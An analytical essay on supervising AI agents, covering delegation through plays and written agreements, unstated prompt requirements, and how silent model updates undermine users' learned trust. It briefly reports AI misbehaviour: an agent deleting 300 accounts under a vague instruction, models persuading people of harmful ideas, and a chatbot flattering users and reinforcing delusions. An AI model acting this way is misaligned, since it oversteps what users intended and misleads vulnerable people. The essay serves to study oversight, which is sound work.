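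The supervisor must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. They may add limits, such as which aircraft to use, whether to fly in formation and how high to climb on take-off. A planning program makes the remaining choices, so a supervisor in a hurry can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. If the supervisor asks for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the program reports that it can't make a plan.

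### A play as a contract

A play also gives people a standard for judging the result. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor won't blame a subordinate who stays within the limits given. Its example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, where several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in endlessly many patterns and still be carrying out the play, but if the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, it isn't a Hail Mary, even if the run gains a lot of ground.

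When something goes wrong, the contract helps the supervisor find out why. The subordinate may not have received the instruction, may have understood its terms differently, or may have been unable to carry it out. A sales manager who types "clean up the customer records" and later finds 300 accounts missing can't easily tell which of these happened. Deleting dormant accounts is a reasonable reading of "clean up", so the agent may have stayed within the instruction.

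The contract also establishes what people need to hear about during the work. In research Miller cites, anaesthetists who supervise several subordinates review the plans at the start, get occasional updates, and accept interruptions for serious departures from the plan. People need an expected course of events to judge what counts as a departure.

Even a play leaves much unstated. A football captain doesn't tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone already knows that rule from life outside the game. Miller calls this background of shared rules and priorities the "backplane", and concedes that giving one to machines is very hard. Playbook's planner needed only a limited one because it could combine only the actions its designers had given it.

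### What plays did for drone operators

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays on six pairs of young men who played video games at least ten hours a week and had never flown an aircraft or operated a drone. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones in eight-minute scenarios. One partner watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. In order of priority, they had to fire on armed vehicles, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages.

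Every pair worked under three conditions: manual control, manual control with extra tools for managing the cameras, and plays. The three plays were watching a place, patrolling a route, and preparing to fire on a target.

| Average result | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, weighted by priority | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Accuracy in firing on armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
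| Time to fire on an armed vehicle in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Plays had the highest overall score, but their lead over manual control was small enough to be due to chance. The overall score didn't include speed, and plays halved the time it took to fire in the city. They also clearly improved the marking of civilian vehicles. But participants answered fewer chat messages with plays than under manual control, and they didn't rate their workload as lower.

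This was a favourable test, because each play matched one of the tasks. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays would probably be a poor match for work that changes often, but they didn't test this. The National Academies' evidence that plays can lighten people's workload in unplanned conditions comes partly from *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both. The lighter workload is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people performed well when the plays fit badly.

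### Five open choices

The manager's sentence has a goal of sorts and nothing else that a play would contain. It leaves at least five choices open:

- **Duplicates:** Are two branches with the same email address one customer or two?
- **Deletions:** May the agent delete a dormant account, or only flag it?
- **Backups:** Should it save a copy of the database first?
- **Deadline:** Does the manager want a rough job by noon or a careful one by Friday?
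- **Whom to ask:** Do doubtful cases go to the manager, the legal team or the person who handles the account?

If the agent guesses each of these correctly 80% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it gets all five right in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of runs. To get all five right in 90% of runs, it would need to guess each one correctly about 98% of the time. If the guesses are not independent, because an agent that understands the firm well tends to get everything right together, an agent with 80% accuracy on each guess could get all five right in as many as 80% of runs.

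If the manager specifies two of the choices in the request, the chance that the agent gets the rest right rises to 51%. Those two should probably be deletions and backups, where mistakes are hardest to undo, even if the agent is more likely to guess wrong about the deadline.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and a language model proposed others. The researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. Scripts and a language-model judge then checked the outputs against all 20. The judge agreed with human checkers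 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. A requirement met 80% of the time didn't count, so 41.1% is not the chance of guessing right on any one attempt. Models did much better with requirements about format (70.7%) than with those that apply only in certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Many of the manager's unstated wishes are conditional, such as asking before merging an account with an unpaid bill.

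Stating everything has a drawback too, because models can miss a larger share of the requirements when a prompt contains many. The two models in this part of the study met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If each of the 19 failed independently at GPT-4o's average rate, about one output in 20 would meet them all. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected many that had no obvious conflict.

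Models also met unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

All these models date from 2024 except o3-mini, which is from January 2025 and appeared only in the guessing test. Current models probably follow a list of 19 requirements much better, so the figures for long prompts are likely out of date. The problem of unstated wishes seems more lasting, since clarifying the instructions still improved repeated success in the 2026 tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

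People are also bad at choosing what to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from the published prompts without being told to, so many of the instructions in those prompts asked for things the model would have done anyway.

### What a sentence can do that a play can't

Miller lists five ways to delegate, and the Playbook prototypes of the time supported only two of them, plans and required actions. Telling the planner not to fly through a certain valley would have meant changing the software. A language-model agent accepts all five in one message:

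| Kind of instruction | Example for the customer records |
|---|---|
| A goal | Each customer should have one accurate record. |
| A plan | Find possible duplicates, show them to me, then merge the ones I approve. |
| Something to avoid | Don't delete accounts or contact customers. |
| Something to include | Save a copy of the database first. |
| A priority | I'd rather keep a duplicate than merge two different customers. |

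The priority may be the most useful line, because it applies to cases that nobody foresaw. Miller recommends priorities when a supervisor has to give instructions well in advance and can't anticipate the circumstances. In Miller's system, the supervisor wrote them as rules that scored each possible situation. The manager can write one sentence instead, but the agent then has to judge how many leftover duplicates to accept to avoid one bad merge.

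Ordinary language can also convey reasons and exceptions. The manager might explain that the firm is moving to a new billing system in May, so accounts with open invoices should stay as they are, apart from the test accounts. No designer would have written a play for that. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) say that formal languages for stating goals are precise, but harder for people to use and less expressive. In their example of how ordinary language can go wrong, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting.

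An agent can reduce such mistakes by asking questions. Playbook did something similar, but its task was easier. Airfield Denial always required the same four items, so Playbook could detect when one was missing. A language-model agent has to recognize on its own that "clean up" could mean several things, and Yang and colleagues cite studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity.

Questions also take up people's time. Bansal and colleagues describe a user who asks for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that several researchers share. The agent could ask which one the user means, but choosing the one who works in the user's field is quicker and usually right. For the customer records, the agent might infer the preferred address format from existing entries but ask about deletions, where a wrong guess does more harm. A question can also expose a disagreement among the people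 giving the instruction, as happened in the scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied.

### Written agreements and approved plans

Plays and ordinary language can be combined. The manager could write the five lines in the table once, add who decides doubtful cases, and save them as "monthly clean-up". This is a play in most respects, since it has a name, a goal, limits and a range of choices left to the agent. The difference is that the manager can write it without a programmer and change it in a minute.

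The agreement could also set how much freedom the agent has for each kind of action. Shively and Sadler describe "working agreements" under which a machine acts and informs the operator, acts unless the operator objects, or offers options and waits. The agent might correct postcodes and tell the manager, archive dormant accounts unless the manager objects, and let the manager choose what to do about possible duplicates. Acting unless the manager objects is risky if the manager is on holiday, because silence then counts as consent.

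Writing an agreement is worthwhile mainly for jobs that recur. Suppose writing one takes two hours and settles all five choices, and the agent follows each line 98.7% of the time. The agent then gets everything right in about 94% of runs instead of 33%. If a bad run wastes an hour, the agreement saves about 37 minutes per run and makes up the two hours spent writing it by the fourth run. The 98.7% rate is probably too high, because it comes from prompts with a single requirement, but the conclusion matches the advice from Fern and colleagues that playbooks suit tasks people carry out regularly. For a job the manager will do once, a short request and a couple of questions may be enough.

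The prompt doesn't have to state everything the agreement covers. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements and checking all of them in the background, including those the prompt leaves out. They also built a program to search for the best subset to state, which raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements the model already met. On a smaller scale, the manager could give the agent a short instruction and judge its work against a longer list. The play would still serve as a contract, without overloading the agent. The firm would have to recheck the whole list after each model update, since the unstated requirements are the ones the model is most likely to stop meeting.

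Somebody also has to update the agreement, or it will become outdated, as the written goals at Microsoft Research did. An agent can store its own procedures, and Bansal and colleagues cite research in which agents did better at web tasks by reusing workflows from earlier tasks. But a workflow the agent wrote for itself is an agreement only if a person has read it.

For a one-off job, the agent can draft a plan and wait for approval. The manager can then judge the work against the approved plan, which also defines which departures are worth an interruption. Users of Claude Code reject a good share of such plans, so they evidently read them, but this doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Some may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, which would still be a benefit of seeing it.

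The plan's contents probably matter more than the manager's approval. A list of steps such as "analyse records" and "resolve duplicates" settles none of the five choices. A more useful plan would settle them all: merge up to 450 pairs, delete nothing, save a copy first, finish by Friday, and send doubtful cases to the manager. The software could then enforce part of the plan by stopping the agent at the first deletion or the 451st merge, but it couldn't check whether the agent had merged the right pairs.

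The experiments with plays are only indirect evidence for any of this. According to the National Academies, nobody had combined plays with deep learning as of 2022, and Playbook's planner could not misread its instructions the way a language model can.

### Comparing the instructions

A trial could first ask managers to write down privately how they would want an agent to handle 50 awkward records. Each manager would then instruct the same agent in one of four ways: one sentence, one sentence plus answers to the agent's questions, a written agreement, or a written agreement plus a plan to approve. The researchers would compare the agent's decisions with each manager's private answers and measure the time people spent writing, answering and reviewing.

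The managers should repeat the job every month for half a year, because an agreement takes the most work at the start. Some records should fall outside the agreement, to test what happens when a play fits badly, which Fern and colleagues did not test. The researchers should also slip faulty plans in among the sound ones.

If a one-sentence instruction plus the agent's questions matched the managers' wishes as often as a written agreement after six months, ordinary language could replace agreed procedures for this kind of work. If agreements did better on the records they covered but worse on unexpected ones, firms should use them for the routine part of a job and have the agent ask about the rest. If managers approved faulty plans about as often as sound ones, plan approval would add delay without giving them real control.

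## Does what people learn about an agent survive a new model?

A sales manager who runs the clean-up every month for half a year will probably work with several models, and the supplier may not announce every change. A written agreement carries over because it's only text, but what the manager has learned about when to trust the agent may not carry over, because it was knowledge of one model.

### How people learn where a machine fails

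People learn about a machine mostly by using it. As they see it succeed and fail, they come to expect success on some kinds of cases and failure on others. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some users sped this up by testing an AI partner on moves where the right choice seemed obvious. Training can also help, as when an instructor warns the manager that the agent confuses branch offices, so the manager needn't find out from a bad merge. Either way, the manager ends up with a rule such as "check the branch offices and trust the rest".

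When the supplier replaces the model, nothing on the screen shows that the rule no longer works. The agent keeps its name and polite style, and lists its merges in the same format. Suppose the new model handles branch offices well but confuses customers who share a surname. The manager keeps checking the branch offices and misses the new mistakes, which are all in records that nobody checks. Having found fewer mistakes than before, the manager reasonably concludes that the agent has improved.

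### A better model and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) named this problem and proposed a way to measure it in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Their workshop paper of the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to decide which discharged patients should join a costly support programme. The system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital, and over a year the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make the wrong decision for some of them.

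In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations of a model. Their compatibility score is the number of cases that both the old and new models get right, divided by the number that the old model gets right.

Suppose the old model handles 80 of 100 pairs of customer records correctly, and the manager has learned to check the other 20, so no errors remain. The new model handles 90 correctly but fails on six of the trusted 80. It still handles 74 of those 80 correctly, so its backward compatibility is 92.5%.

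| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Pairs the manager checks | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Team's accuracy | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The update improves the model but makes the team worse until the manager relearns what to check. Sixteen of the manager's 20 checks are now unnecessary, while six errors go unchecked. The update may still be worth having because it halves the checking, as the last column shows. The models' accuracy alone doesn't show these effects, because a rise from 80% to 90% is consistent with any compatibility from 87.5% to 100%.

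Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect on people. Online workers judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Someone who always accepted would break even on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that nobody could become an expert on the objects themselves.

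After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, it still failed on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which left errors on only some of the objects Marvin had previously misjudged, such as small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. Compatible updates improved the team's results. People with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

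The payments make this result less surprising. A player who knew exactly when to accept could earn only about 15 cents more from the better Marvin over the remaining 75 objects, so one wrong acceptance would cancel the gain. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and a milder one would have made the update look better. But the players saw the result of every decision immediately, while the sales manager may not hear about a bad merge for weeks, so relearning would probably take longer in an office.

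### Training a model to keep its old successes

Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using three datasets (repeat offending, deaths in hospital and credit risk) and two types of classifier. The second classifier was better in all six comparisons, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 40% to 76%.

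Training works by reducing a "loss", a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. The standard loss ignores what the previous model got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a penalty they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right)

If λ is 1, a mistake on one of the old model's successes counts twice. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a substantial loss.

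Only the supplier can train a model this way, and a supplier with many customers doesn't know which cases each customer has learned to trust the model on. The penalty doesn't require this knowledge because it protects every case the old model got right, including cases no user relied on.

### What newer language models get wrong

Language models show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompt to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then compared the grades with people's. They counted a regression when the old model had matched the human grade exactly and the new one didn't.

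| Update | Old model right | New model right | Regressions | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | 62% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 95% |

The accuracy figures average two test sets, and the last column is calculated from the others. The table treats the regression rates as shares of all grades. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that can't be right, because it would mean a loss of about 16 percentage points and accuracy fell by 21.

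The Llama update is most like the doctor's. The new model was much more accurate, but it failed on more than a quarter of what the old one had got right. The last Gemini update caused few regressions by comparison, and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but overall accuracy can stay stable while individual grades change in both directions.

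Giving the models a more detailed procedure didn't reliably reduce regressions. When they had to work through a fixed set of questions about each passage, regressions fell from 28.0% to 11.5% in the GPT update but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% in the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. The study is good evidence that regressions happen, but its rates don't reliably predict how many an office would see, because grading passages is much simpler than cleaning up a database and a careful firm would adjust its prompts for a new model.

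If the manager could predict which cases would regress, they could check only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested possible warning signs in six updates of small open models and found none that was best across multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tasks. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. The old model's low confidence was also a weak guide on programming tasks, so people can't assume that an update will disturb only the hard cases.

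Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net benefit, a gain of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Many of their signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which a firm renting a closed model doesn't have.

### Changes with and without notice

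When a supplier announces an update, the manager knows when to start doubting old habits but may not learn much else. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, and covered three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released between March and June 2025. On some extreme topics, the last version tried about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. Nobody could have inferred the size of this improvement from the release alone.

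In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied changes that affect users but are not publicly disclosed. They reviewed nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine use versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can fix to one version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one described in its safety documents.

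The concern dates back at least to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which found that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. Those models are no longer in use, but behaviour still changes while a model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 on conversations with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, and compared the results with an earlier project's from August. In August, bad behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common as good behaviour such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed.

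The name "latest" implies that the model behind it will change, so OpenAI broke no promise, and the new model was better. Still, someone who had learned in August what to expect would have been wrong in October, and couldn't have known from the name, which stayed the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such changes occur. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. The method is very sensitive and doesn't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so some of these changes may have been too small for users to notice.

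A change that looks like a silent model update can have another cause. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4o through a reseller and got opposite results in May and June 2026. Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update, but the original result returned later in June when Liu reached the model by another route, so the reseller could equally have caused it.

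An agent's software can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around its coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Later it added an instruction to write less, which lowered scores by 3% on one of its tests. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish users' complaints from normal variation. It has since reversed or fixed all three changes.

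InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds of the software. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis. People rely on habits like researching first without thinking about them. If the clean-up agent has always looked up unpaid bills before merging, the manager may never have written that down as a requirement.

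The firm can cause similar changes by altering the agent's tools, memory or instructions. These changes are easier to manage because someone at the firm knows when they were made and can reverse them. But a correction written for the old set-up can become a mistake in the new one, as Lou and colleagues predicted.

### Pilots and new colleagues

Defenders of teaming theory can reply that people have always had to relearn their partners. Pilots retrain when an airline buys new aircraft, and offices cope when an experienced clerk leaves. This is a good argument against the view that shared mental models require a partner who never changes.

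However, the airline knows about the new aircraft long before it arrives, instructors know how it differs from the old one, and pilots train before they carry passengers. Colleagues can see that a new clerk is new, and they usually watch a newcomer more closely for a while. But a supplier can replace a model overnight under the same name, and it doesn't know which of this firm's records the new model will handle differently.

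Models also change at a different pace. According to Yu and colleagues, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026, or about one every five weeks. In the example with 100 pairs of records, suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error takes an hour to repair. Until the manager relearns, the new model adds six hours of work per 100 pairs. Afterwards, it saves 50 minutes per 100 because the manager has fewer pairs to check. If relearning takes 100 pairs, the manager needs another 720 to make up the lost time. At 400 pairs a month, the total is about two months, so the next model would arrive before the manager had made up the time.

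The result depends heavily on how long errors take to repair. If each one took only five minutes, the manager would recover the loss within another 60 pairs. Frequent updates may also be small, as the last Gemini update was. The comparison with pilots and clerks holds reasonably well when mistakes are quick to repair, updates are minor, or the team handles enough cases to learn quickly. It is weakest for a monthly job whose mistakes are slow to repair, where the manager may see each model only once.

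### Keeping people's knowledge current

A firm can slow the pace of change by using a fixed version of the model and skipping some releases. This gives people time to learn one model properly, but the software around the model can still change, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. Going back to an old version after people have adapted to the new one can also be disruptive. Yu and colleagues found that updating from Llama 3 to 3.1 caused regressions in 6.7% of grades, while going back caused them in 21.8%.

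Before adopting a new version, the firm can run it on a regression test, a set of the firm's own cases with known answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping the cases by risk and setting a separate threshold for each group, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure. For the customer records, the firm might require the model to get the branch office right in 95% of cases and never delete an account that is in a legal dispute. If the new model missed either threshold, somebody would review it before the firm switched.

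The test has to include cases that the old model handled well. A firm that tested only the old model's 20 failures, which are the natural cases to collect, would find 16 of them fixed and approve the update. If it tested ten of the 80 trusted pairs, chosen at random, it would have about a 56% chance of including at least one of the six new errors. With 30 pairs, the chance would be about 95%.

*RADE* (2026) recommends also counting the cases where the type of outcome changes, for example from asking the manager to merging without asking. Some changes will be improvements, so the count only identifies cases for people to review. It also misses changes that leave the type of outcome the same, such as a merge that now keeps the wrong address.

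Variation between runs complicates all of these tests. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every case would have a backward compatibility of 90% with itself, lower than the 92.5% in the example, even though nothing had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts by comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. This comparison would have helped Chishti and colleagues, whose small trial found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation is at least as good an explanation.

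The test should also use the same settings as the real work. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was partly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers seemed unaffected while it could reason before replying. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the harmful advice affected its answers. A firm that tests an agent with long reasoning and then shortens it to save money may get different behaviour from what it approved. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns against changing the model and the prompt together, because the firm then can't easily tell which change caused a problem.

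A change notice based on the test results can be much more useful than the supplier's. "Branch offices are now reliable; check customers who share a surname" gives the manager a new rule to replace the old one, while the manager can't act on "improved reasoning". But a notice may not change what people do. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it told users how to raise it, and most kept the new default. Some may have preferred the faster replies, so this isn't clear evidence that they ignored the notices.

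The manager could also go through a renewed familiarisation before the first real run, working through 20 or 30 test cases with the new model, including the ones whose results had changed, and predicting each result before seeing it. This might take an hour, far less than retraining a pilot, because the regression test has already found many of the differences. The manager could then check more merges than usual for the first few runs. The idea follows from Bansal and colleagues' findings on relearning, but their experiment didn't test any way to speed relearning up.

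### Following people through several updates

A trial could let managers learn one agent well and then replace its model every five weeks for six months. One group would get no notice, a second a general announcement, a third a list of the kinds of case the agent now handled differently, and a fourth the list and an hour of practice. The researchers would also need a group that kept the original model. They would need another that received false notices of an update, since a notice might make people check more of everything.

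After each change, the researchers would count the errors that managers let through on cases where they used to trust the agent, the checks they no longer needed to make, and the cases it took them to recover. They should also ask managers to estimate the agent's chance of success on each kind of case. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on how people's expectations of an AI change with experience, to try to separate inertia from learning. The distinction matters because a manager who never revises an estimate needs a different remedy from one who revises it too slowly.

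If the practised group recovered within a few dozen cases after every update, firms could retrain people for each new model much as airlines retrain pilots for new aircraft, but with shorter courses. If recovery regularly took more than five weeks of work, even with the list and the practice, people's knowledge of the agent would be out of date most of the time, and firms would have to keep each model for longer or stop depending on that knowledge. The later updates would be the most informative, because people may get better at relearning with practice, or may stop trying after the third or fourth new model.
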